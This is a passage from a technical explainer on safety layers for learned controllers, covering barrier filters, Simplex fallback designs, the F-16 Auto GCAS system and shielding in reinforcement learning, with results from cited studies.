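The proof behind the filter assumes that it adjusts the command continuously. Suppose instead that it holds each command for half a second, with *a* = 5. At 8 metres and 3 m/s it allows full throttle, which takes the car to 6.375 m and 3.5 m/s. It then commands braking at 0.64 m/s² for another half-second. The car is now 4.71 m from the wall but needs 5.05 m to stop, so it will hit the wall even though every command satisfied the condition when the filter issued it. The switch does not have this problem because it tests the state at the end of the interval.

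Bhave and Khound found the same gap in simulated vehicles that updated their commands 20 times a second. In every set of runs, *h* became negative at some point, and in between one and seven runs a vehicle entered the 40 cm margin around an obstacle, by up to 25 cm.

The switch has its own weakness, because it relies on a model that may be wrong. At 8 metres and 3 m/s, it allowed the throttle request with 25 cm to spare. If the brakes are 5 per cent weaker than the model assumes, the car needs 6.45 m to stop but has only 6.375 m. A robust barrier function guards against this by requiring the safety condition to hold for every error within a stated range. For the car, an engineer could assume braking of 0.9 m/s², which lowers the top speed allowed at 8 metres from 4 to about 3.8 m/s.

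That remedy works only if the machine has enough control to spare. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers together with a barrier filter on six simulated balancing and flying tasks. With the intended dynamics, their main method never broke a constraint the filter protected. When they made the quadrotor 5 per cent heavier in the two three-dimensional tasks, the quadrotor broke protected limits in every episode. Replacing the filter's learned model with the simulator's own physical model of the unmodified quadrotor did not help. Thrust could vary by only 10 per cent around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half the available control.

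Command limits also cause trouble when a designer leaves them out of the barrier. Suppose the rule is that the car's speed in metres per second must not exceed half its remaining distance in metres. A car with unlimited brakes could always obey it. At 20 metres the rule permits 10 m/s, but the real car needs 50 metres to stop from that speed. At 2 metres it permits only 1 m/s, though the car could stop in time from 2 m/s. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested barriers of this kind on a simulated vehicle with the same dynamics as the car. With a limit of half the remaining distance, 99.95 per cent of the runs that could have been safe were safe, though the vehicle performed its task less well than it safely could have. With a limit of three times the distance, none of the runs that could have been safe were safe.

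Barriers can also conflict, as when the wall ahead requires braking and a lorry behind requires acceleration. The quadratic program then has no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for this case, so a filter doesn't entirely remove the need for one.

A filter enforces only the limits its designers specify. In one of Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's drone tasks, the filter enforced a minimum altitude but not the limits on speed, angle and rotation. The drone never went below the minimum altitude, yet it exceeded at least one of the other limits on 12.6 per cent of steps, about as often as a drone without a filter.

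### Learned barrier functions

Barrier functions are hard to derive for complicated machines, so researchers train neural networks to serve as *h*. They sample many states, label those from which a simulated fallback would fail, and penalise the network wherever it misclassifies a state or breaks the barrier condition. This approach scales to machines too complex for grid-based methods, but it puts an unverified network inside the safety layer, which is meant to be simple and assured.

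A barrier network is a better candidate for proof than a learned controller because it only has to satisfy a single inequality. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions and calculates upper and lower bounds on the network's value and slope in each. If the bounds prove the inequality, that region needs no further checking. If they prove a violation, the network is not a valid barrier. Otherwise the program splits the region and tries again. The method certified all six test networks, including one in 1.7 seconds that took an older solver more than ten minutes. But the test systems had only two to four state variables, and the slowest proof took 36 minutes and about three million regions.

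Evidence for larger machines is statistical. Bhave and Khound trained a barrier for their 12-variable quadrotor, and its condition held at more than 99 per cent of the states they sampled near the boundary. They then simulated 576 flights from rest, half of them on maps they had not used during development. With the barrier alone, five flights collided. None did when they added a check of the predicted next states and an emergency brake, neither of which they had certified. The barrier still helped, because when they removed it and kept the added protection, 10 or 23 of 288 flights collided, depending on how many steps ahead they ran the check.

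They also compared learned barriers with a standard hand-designed one, which was better on the simple vehicle that resembles the car. In 262 fast starts where braking could have prevented a collision, the learned barrier allowed 22 collisions and the best hand-tuned setting allowed none. On the quadrotor and a simulated planar aircraft, the learned barrier was better at recognising which fast starts were safe. It accepted 118 of them, and none led to a collision. The hand-designed barrier either accepted few or, at more permissive settings, accepted many that ended in collisions. Learning a barrier therefore seems worthwhile only when the machine is too complicated for a good formula.

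Zhang and colleagues went further and trained the whole filter, for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. One network estimates the worst harm that would follow from an action, and another replaces a harmful action with a nearby one that the first network rates as safe. In simulation, the robot had to walk without entering areas that represented people. It stayed out in 99.95 per cent of runs with the filter and 80.37 per cent without it. When the researchers also pushed the robot, the figures were 85.45 and 21.53 per cent. If no safe action seemed available, the filter chose the least harmful action it could find, which sometimes meant falling away from the person.

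These gains look smaller when compared with those of a hand-designed filter based on a simplified model of the robot. That filter also reached 99.95 per cent in the walking task, though with a lower task score, and it reached 84.52 per cent when the robot was pushed. Zhang and colleagues say their own filter has no formal guarantee, and they did not collect safety statistics when they demonstrated it on a real robot.

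Predictive safety filters look ahead over several future steps before they approve a command. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a test with a real car and a human driver on an oval track. The filter slowed the car before a turn and changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) to keep it on the track. The method in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the filter's optimisation problem instead of deriving it from a model of the machine. The paper gives a sufficient condition for proving lasting safety, and the filter needs much less computation per step than conventional predictive filters. The proof does not yet allow for uncertainty in the system, and the method has been tested only on benchmark tasks, with tests on real machines planned for later.

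### Whether the guarantee survives a new controller

Engineers can retrain the learned controller without repeating the verification if the barrier is exact, like the car's *h*, because *h* is valid for every command any controller might request. A barrier that is valid almost everywhere must be verified again after retraining, because the controller determines which states and commands the machine encounters.

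*Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* gives a 2025 example from a navigation task based on camera images. All the learned barriers performed poorly with a simple controller that headed for the goal, but the paper's own barrier had no collisions when paired with controllers trained to imitate recorded behaviour.

Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron traced a similar failure to the model inside their filter. Using data from one controller, they had set the filter's safety margin to cover 95 per cent of the model's prediction errors. On newly trained controllers for one drone task, the margin typically covered only 31 per cent, and in the worst drone case only 3 per cent. The first controller had nearly always responded to the same state in the same way, so the effect of its commands could not be separated from the effect of the state in the data. The fitted model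 had the wrong sign for one of the four motors. Adding much more random variation to the commands during data collection raised typical coverage on the drone tasks to between 88 and 96 per cent.

A filter can also adjust itself during operation. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) change the threshold for switching to the fallback according to how wrong the filter's recent predictions have been. In simulation, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. They call the result a soft guarantee, since the filter has to make errors before it can adjust to them.

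Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron tested each finished controller together with its filter in 300 new episodes and accepted the pair if no more than eight were unsafe. Passing supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that at most 5 per cent of episodes are unsafe. Of the 80 controllers they had trained with the filter, 68 passed. The test needs no assumptions about the model, but 5 per cent of episodes is far more than one failure in a billion flight hours. The result also applies only to one fixed controller under the test conditions, so anyone who retrains the controller has to run the test again.

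## The fallback controller

The monitor allows only commands that the fallback controller could recover from, so a better fallback gives the learned controller more freedom and lets the monitor intervene later and less often.

A fallback has to take effect in time, work from every state in which the learned controller may act, and bring the machine to a condition it can maintain.

How early a fallback controller must act depends on the response times of both the computer and the machine. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, tested collision-avoidance networks on simulated F-16s. The networks' designers intended a strong turn command to turn an aircraft at 3 degrees per second, but an F-16 has to roll before its heading starts to change. A fallback controller that ignores this delay will start the turn too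 late.

The Boeing 777 carries a second set of control laws, taken from the 747, as a fallback. To make sure the fallback works from every state the main controller can reach, engineers limit the 777's normal laws, which should keep the aircraft in states where the 747 laws could stabilise it. The 747 laws have a long service record, but it comes from a different aircraft and cannot by itself show that they suit the 777.

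The same reasoning applies to conditions outside the machine. If engineers have verified a braking fallback only on dry roads, the learned controller should not drive on ice, even if it performs well there. Coverage means the operating conditions in which both the monitor and the fallback work.

### Where a recovery can end

For many ground robots, standing still is safe. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and a drone could fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Fixed-wing aircraft have to keep moving to stay in the air, so a group of them could fly in circles that do not cross while people decide what to do. A spacecraft near another can move to an orbit that stays clear of it without further thrust.

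Some of these endings are temporary, because a circling aircraft eventually runs out of fuel and small forces gradually alter an orbit. A temporary ending is good enough if a person or another fallback can take over in time. An airliner needs a fallback that can keep it flying until the pilots land, such as the 777's second set of control laws.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that halts in a fast lane may cause a crash. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues studied a harder case, the artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin makes blood glucose dangerously low, and the device cannot remove insulin once it has been delivered, so its fallback can only turn off the pump. The monitor must therefore reject any dose after which glucose could fall below the safe range even with the pump off.

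Turning off the pump is not a lasting solution either, because these patients need insulin to live. In the experiment, the monitor guarded only against low glucose, and avoiding high glucose depended on the network's training. Phan and colleagues say that the rule for returning control to the network does not affect safety. This is true of the low-glucose limit their monitor enforces, but a real patient would also be harmed if the pump stayed off too long.

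### A verified fallback that hands control back

In early Simplex systems, a controller that had made an unsafe request stayed off until a person re-enabled it. Some later designs return control automatically.

Phan and colleagues' simulated rover has a classic verified fallback that begins by braking as hard as possible. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 20 cm to stop. The designers added 20 cm of clearance and 1 cm for gaps between sensors, so at full speed the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 41 cm. Braking alone could leave the rover stopped too close to an obstacle to resume its task, so the fallback then picks a safe direction at random and drives that way until every obstacle is at least 81 cm away.

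Neural Simplex uses the time under the fallback to correct the network:

1. The network controls the machine until it requests a command from which the fallback might be unable to recover. The monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over.
2. The network continues to propose commands, but the machine does not carry them out. A simulation predicts the result of each one for a single step.
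3. A training program penalises unrecoverable commands heavily, rewards good ones and updates the network.
4. The monitor returns control when the machine is far enough from danger, or when a simulation shows that the retrained network would not trigger another switch soon.

The rover made 10,000 trips through a fixed field of 12 obstacles, and the fallback stepped in on 456 of them, which produced about 71,000 updates for retraining the network. Phan and colleagues tested the network without a safety layer from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. Retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable request from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these updates, probably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. But the test used the same obstacles,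 and eight runs in 1,000 with an unrecoverable request is still far too many to remove the safety layer.

For the artificial pancreas, the researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained network. The fallback stepped in on 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and on none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the safety layer, the original network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 starting points, while the retrained network never did. The patient was a linear mathematical model, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a network could safely adapt to a real person.

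The choice of training examples made a large difference in tests on a simulated pendulum. The researchers trained some networks on the fallback's replacement commands and others on their own rejected commands, with a penalty attached. The networks trained on replacement commands issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained on their rejected commands never did.

### Checking each plan instead of proving the fallback

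For a complicated machine, engineers may be unable to prove that any fallback works from every state it might face. Black-Box Simplex avoids the need for such a proof by checking one specific escape plan at a time. The system starts with a stored sequence of commands that is known to be safe, and then repeats these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. A second controller, which may also be unverified, builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition meant to be safe forever.
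3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the monitor keeps the old plan.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step. When only one command remains, the machine repeats it.

The safety proof shows that the stored plan is always safe, because it is safe at the start, only another safe plan can replace it, and what remains of a safe plan after one step is still safe. Both controllers can therefore be wrong at every step without causing an accident. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: all its commands are recoverable, the second controller always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

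When the fallback is a stored plan, the safety argument depends on the monitor and its model of the machine. The plan is a fixed list of commands, so it can't measure and correct as it runs, the way a braking controller does. If wind or sensor errors make the machine's position uncertain, the uncertainty grows as the plan runs, and the monitor has to reject plans that a fallback able to react could have carried out safely.

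Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to cross a circle to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. They weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. In a test with seven robots, the second controller proposed paths that crossed, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. In a test with twelve, the monitor rejected the new plan ten times, but every robot reached its target and the smallest gap was 1.724 units. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the seven-robot case, the check took at most about two milliseconds.

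The second controller in the F-16 tests was a set of networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for two aircraft, and the researchers had adapted them to larger groups. The aircraft flew toward the centre of a circle, and the monitor required them to stay 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
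|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent them on much wider detours. With fifteen, the aircraft ended up circling as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

These margins are thin, and they depend on the monitor's model matching the simulated aircraft. The simulation could also be too slow. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If it handled fifteen aircraft one after another, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions. A real system would probably need faster hardware or several processors to follow each plan to its end.

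### A fallback for each component

A robot usually has several unverified parts, and one fallback for all of them can be as hard to verify as the robot itself. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that gives each unverified part its own monitor and fallback. The paper's surveillance drone has one monitor and fallback for planning routes, another for following them and a third for the battery.

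After taking over, the fallback must keep the drone within the safe region and bring it to a smaller, safer region, where the monitor returns control to the learned controller. If the battery is low, the fallback abandons the mission and lands the drone while there is still enough charge.

Desai and colleagues first flew the drone without this protection. A widely used autopilot overshot its turns at high speed and hit obstacles. A learned controller followed a figure of eight on most runs but strayed dangerously from it on some. With the safety layers in place, the drone remained safe in simulation and in real flights, even after the researchers inserted bugs into the main controller. To simplify the task, they used fixed obstacles at known positions and assumed no wind and reliable estimates of the drone's state.

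Separate fallbacks can require different actions at once. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) simulated two delivery robots with three monitors each. If the robots were about to collide, one waited for the other. If a robot was about to leave its permitted area, it skipped to its next destination, and if its battery was low, it drove to a charging station. The programmers had to rank these responses by hand, and they put collisions first and the battery last. A robot that waits to avoid a collision uses up charge it needs to reach the charging station, so a safety proof has to cover how the fallbacks interact as well as each fallback on its own.

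### Switching among several fallbacks

Engineers can also give a machine several fallbacks for the same danger, each suited to different states. Jäger and colleagues did this for a wheeled robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They used two versions of one path-following controller. The slower version could recover from more states, and the faster one usually returned to the path sooner.

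The monitor admits a command if either fallback could recover from the predicted next state, and it records which one. If neither could, the recorded fallback takes over. During the recovery, the monitor may switch to the faster fallback once the robot reaches a state which that fallback can handle. It never switches back during the same recovery, so the two cannot alternate endlessly.

In simulation, Jäger and colleagues reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds and ran each arrangement 1,000 times. The robot never strayed more than 98 cm from the path. With both fallbacks available, the robot could drift an average of 44 cm from the path before the main controller lost control, compared with 41 cm with only the slower fallback and 39 cm with only the faster one.

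On the real robot, every arrangement broke the limit when the monitor looked ahead by a single step of 0.05 seconds, as it had in these simulations. In one test the robot strayed 11.4 metres. The model had left out wheel slip, motor delays and limits on acceleration. When the monitor looked ahead half a second, each fallback used alone kept the robot within the limit, across 86 interventions in total. The pair broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, after switching directly to the faster fallback during a recovery. Every arrangement stayed within the limit only when the monitor looked ahead three-quarters of a second. The extra fallback had therefore given the robot a few more centimetres of room in simulation but introduced a new way to fail on the real robot.

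They then put a network trained to imitate a human driver behind the safety layer and tested it on an urban track, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. Over three runs, the fallbacks activated briefly an average of once per run, not counting activations at the start and finish. The robot stayed within 41 cm of its path.

### The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed it over nearly three decades. The pilot is the controller it guards against, and may have passed out, become disoriented or fixated on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into terrain.

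The system gets the aircraft's position from GPS and the height of the ground from a digital map. It uses the simulated-recovery check, continually predicting the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and comparing it with the terrain ahead. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the system activates the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot abruptly rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

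The system's designers ranked their aims in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because the system is active on many flights that are in no danger of one. An unnecessary recovery during a low pass could cause an accident, and frequent interruptions would give pilots reason to distrust the system. It therefore waits until the last moment, when a competent pilot would already have pulled up.

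The pilot can override the fallback controller, according to Defence Blog. The Therac-25 showed the danger of letting a user overrule a safety layer, but here the pilot may know about something that is missing from the map. The protection is weaker for a disoriented pilot, who might feel sure the aircraft is level and use the override, than for an unconscious pilot, who will not use it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a recovery over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for a recovery, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Auto GCAS activated at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000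 feet above the ground, about three seconds from impact at the average speed of the fall.

The manoeuvre gets the aircraft away from the ground but does not land it, so the fallback protects the pilot only temporarily. That is often enough, because loss of consciousness from high g-forces is usually brief and a pilot who recovers can fly home. A pilot who stays unconscious will still need help before the fuel runs out.

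Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That is the latest count, up from the company's May 2020 count of 10 pilots and nine aircraft. The manufacturer's figures leave out unnecessary activations and crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. Still, other operators are adopting the system. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, Israel is buying it for its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

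## Shields in reinforcement learning

Auto GCAS protects pilots who already know how to fly, but a controller trained by reinforcement learning starts with no knowledge of its task and learns by trial and error. The learning program, called the agent, chooses an action, observes how the environment changes and receives a number called the reward. Over many trials it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a balance between exploration, trying new actions to gather information, and exploitation, using the best actions found so far. The agent must explore to improve, but if it explores freely, it will sooner or later try something harmful.

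A shield is a safety layer that blocks any action from which the environment could force a violation of a formal rule. An agent trained with a penalty for accidents must have some accidents before the penalty changes its policy, whereas a shield blocks the harmful action beforehand. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, in which engineers design the monitor and the fallback controller. With a shield, engineers write the rule and a model of the environment, and a program computes which actions are safe and what to do instead of an unsafe one.

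### From a rule to a set of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, set out the method that later work builds on. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. One of their examples is a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it moves too often. Part of its rule is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

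G means "at every step" and each X means "one step later". The formula therefore requires that whenever the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for two steps after that. The method handles safety rules, which say that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. It then works as follows:

1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine with a finite number of states that reads one observation and one action at each step. The automaton remembers only what the rule refers to, such as how recently the valve moved. It enters an error state when the rule is broken.
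2. The designer describes the environment as a second automaton, called an abstraction. It has to allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more.
3. The program pairs the states of the two automata to form a game. One player stands for the environment and chooses the observations. The other chooses the actions and loses if the game reaches an error state.
4. The program deletes the error states. It then deletes every state from which the environment could force the game into a deleted state, and repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. The remaining states are the winning states.
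5. During training and use, the shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a winning state.

The winning states are the game's version of the safe set. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind the shield never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

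Their tank holds 100 litres, and its valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to 2 litres a second could then fill the tank. The program derived this limit, which nobody had written into the rule.

### A tank small enough to solve by hand

In a smaller tank, the level is always a whole number. An open valve adds 1 or 2 units a step, and a closed one removes 0 or 1. The controller chooses a valve setting every two steps, so between choices an open valve raises the level by 2 to 4 units and a closed one lowers it by up to 2. The exact change cannot be predicted, so the shield has to account for every possibility.

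| Level | Highest level after opening | Lowest level after closing | Safe setting with limits 1 to 6 | Safe setting with limits 1 to 5, first check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | open | open |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | open | none |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | closed | closed |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | closed | closed |
| 5 | 9 | 3 | closed | closed |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | closed | outside the limits |

Because the tank is so small, each level has only one safe setting if the level has to stay between 1 and 6. That setting always leads to another level within the limits. The shield, shown in the fourth column of the table, therefore leaves the agent no choice.

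Lowering the upper limit to 5 leaves level 2 without a safe setting. Opening the valve could overfill the tank and closing it could empty it, so the program deletes level 2. At levels 3 and 4, closing the valve could now leave the tank at level 2, and opening it would overfill the tank, so the program deletes both. The only option was to close the valve at level 5 and to open it at level 1. Either action leads to level 3, 4 or 5 and so risks reaching a deleted level, so the program deletes levels 1 and 5 too, which leaves no winning state and therefore no shield.

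A monitor that checked only as far as the next choice would have let the valve close at level 3, since the level stays within the limits until then. At the next choice, the level could have been 2, with no safe option left.

The result also depends on the wording of the rule. If the controller must hold each setting for *at least* two steps and may then extend it one step at a time, it can now leave the valve as it is for one more step at level 2. This is safe whether the valve is open or closed. Every level again has a safe option when a choice is due, and a shield exists for limits of 1 to 5.

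### Before or after the agent chooses

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

The preemptive version needs a learning algorithm that can handle a changing list of actions. The post-posed version works with any algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training, but during training the designer must choose how the agent learns from an action the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options. The agent can record a penalty for the action it requested, which discourages it from requesting that action again. Or it can credit the requested action with the reward that the replacement earned, which does nothing to discourage the request. Neither option guarantees that the final policy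 will never request an unsafe action, so the shield has to stay on after training.

The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, from which the shield picks the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions from a single step.

Standard proofs that a learning algorithm will find the best policy still apply, because the shield and the environment together form an environment of the kind those proofs assume. The agent may need to observe the shield's state for this to hold. In the tank example, the best action depends on both the water level and how recently the valve moved.

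### How shields affect training

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings. A desktop computer took two seconds to compute the shield for a robot on a 9 × 9 grid with walls and bombs, and 0.6 seconds for a robot avoiding a moving opponent on a 15 × 9 grid. It took two seconds for a simulated car driving round a block and less than a second for the tank. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the one without, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the tank, agents found an optimal policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one. In the Atari game Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield kept the agent within the rules and made no difference to its score.

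Shields can speed up learning because the agent spends less time on disasters and, with a post-posed shield, can learn about both the blocked action and its replacement at once. But on the 15 × 9 grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest route. Agents that submitted one action at a time or received penalties settled on worse routes.

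Pranger and Könighofer (2026) argue in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners have seldom used shields because the tools did not fit their software. Their Python library, TempestPy, computes a shield once before training and wraps it around an environment written for Gymnasium, a widely used interface. They also supply a set of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile agents, and a program that generates the formal model of each world.

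In one of these worlds, an adversary patrols the route to the goal. Agents with a shield quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while agents without one never learned to avoid it, and the number of times it caught them rose steadily throughout training. Each result is an average over only five runs, but the contrast is large.

In both papers, the models matched the grid worlds exactly. The experiments therefore show how a shield affects learning when its model is right, but not how often an engineer's model of a real machine would be wrong.

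### Rules that allow a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. On a slippery floor, that may rule out nearly every action, so designers often prefer a rule that permits a small probability of failure. The shield can calculate each action's risk, meaning the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible, and allow the action if its risk is below a threshold. TempestPy works this way. If every available action exceeds the threshold, its preemptive shield offers the least risky ones.

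But these risks add up over a run. Suppose an action causes an accident 1 per cent of the time and otherwise returns the agent to where it was. A shield with a threshold of 1 per cent allows the action every time, yet an agent that takes it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of an accident. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shield "provably enforces the specified safety threshold", but with a threshold above zero this guarantee applies to each decision, not to a whole run. On their slippery floor, agents with shields set to thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent still fell into lava a small number of times during training.

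Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that choosing a better threshold cannot always solve the problem. They prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of failure, some environments have no shield that both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

The proof uses an example with five states, equivalent to a coin toss that sends a robot into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe door and a door that destroys the robot, and the safety rule allows destruction with a probability of at most one half. A policy that takes the bad door in only one room is within this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always destroys the robot. When a policy chooses the bad door in one room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the other. A shield that allows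 the bad door in both rooms therefore permits the policy that always fails, while a shield that blocks it in either room interferes with a policy that was safe.

A shield therefore has to assume something about the paths the agent did not take. An optimistic shield assumes the agent would have acted as safely as possible on them. It never blocks a safe policy, but it may allow an unsafe one. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst, so it guarantees safety, but in the experiments by Heck and colleagues it allowed no more than a classical shield. They also propose saturated shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any other policy. In the example, such a shield might allow the bad door in the first room and always block it in the second.

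The method approaches a saturated shield by first allowing only the safest actions, then adding others one at a time and checking after each addition that the whole shield is still safe. The resulting shields were much more permissive than the other safe ones, though building them can take many recorded decisions. The program can learn during operation, but it may add new permissions only between runs. If it added them during a run, it would allow the bad door in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would always be destroyed.

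### A risk budget and unknown probabilities

The agent can avoid the impossibility result by giving the shield more information. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, le Court (2025) obtains a strict guarantee during both training and testing by adding information to the state that the agent and the shield use. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent an initial budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the agent's current budget.

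In the two-room example, the agent must set a budget for each room before the coin toss. It can assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, or one half to each. The shield then no longer needs an estimate of what would have happened in the other room. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits is safe and that, under certain conditions, the best permitted policy gets practically as much reward as the best safe one. To keep training simple, their software spreads any spare budget evenly over the next states, which permits fewer policies. In the example, this would rule out always taking the bad door in one room and never in the other.

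The budget method requires the probability of each outcome, which designers rarely know. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities from samples and calculate a range around each estimate, with 95 per cent confidence that every range contains the true value. The shield then uses the worst probabilities within those ranges.

They compared this robust shield with one built as if the estimates were exact, using six test environments and between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The simpler shield often led to high rewards, but it frequently missed the required level of safety when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met that level wherever they could build one. With too few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no policy could satisfy the rule in the worst case, so no shield existed. With more samples, the robust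 shield's rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a requirement such as 95 per cent safety, so the proof is better evidence than the tests that the shield meets such a requirement.

The data are hard to collect. The Pacman model had 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples of each action in every state would require about 92 million samples per action. The samples also have to include dangerous actions, so they came from a simulator. Sampling can't prove that an event never happens, so the designer has to know in advance which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability.

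### When the rules leave no safe action

The robust shield handles uncertain probabilities. A harder case arises when the environment does something the designer had ruled out. Georgescu and colleagues illustrate this with a pump in a mine. One rule requires the pump to run after the water gets high, and another requires it to stay off after methane appears, because running it might cause an explosion. The designer assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the rules conflict and the shield has no action to allow.

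Their system checks for such broken assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent and searches for new assumptions that fit what has happened. If no shield can satisfy the rules under the new assumptions, it also weakens the rules. It then computes a new shield. In the mine, it changed the first rule so that high water requires pumping only when there is no methane.

A mine will flood if its pump never runs, so the designers also required high water to clear eventually. No shield could guarantee this if methane might stay forever, so they assumed that methane-free periods of at least two steps keep recurring. The shield blocks actions that would make progress impossible, but it doesn't force the agent to make progress.

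The table shows how several controllers performed after training, when high water and methane could occur together. Rewards are negative because they measure costs, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Reward | Runs that obeyed the repaired rules | Steps on which the shield overrode the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% | no shield |
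| Learned, no shield | −672 | 0% | no shield |
| Learned, fixed shield for the original rules | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| Learned, self-repairing shield | −765 | 100% | 19% |
| Learned with penalties for violations | −691 | 1% | no shield |

The learned controller with the self-repairing shield was much cheaper to run than the fixed controller and followed the rules equally well. The agent trained with penalties followed the rules throughout training but failed almost completely once conditions changed.

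In a second test, on Seaquest, the researchers made oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. The fixed shields, computed for the old rate, failed in nearly every run, while the self-repairing shield succeeded in every run. Two agents trained with safety constraints instead of a shield also never ran out of oxygen, but they scored 20 and 22 points, compared with 59 for the agent with the self-repairing shield. An agent whose shield had the correct oxygen rate from the start scored 76.

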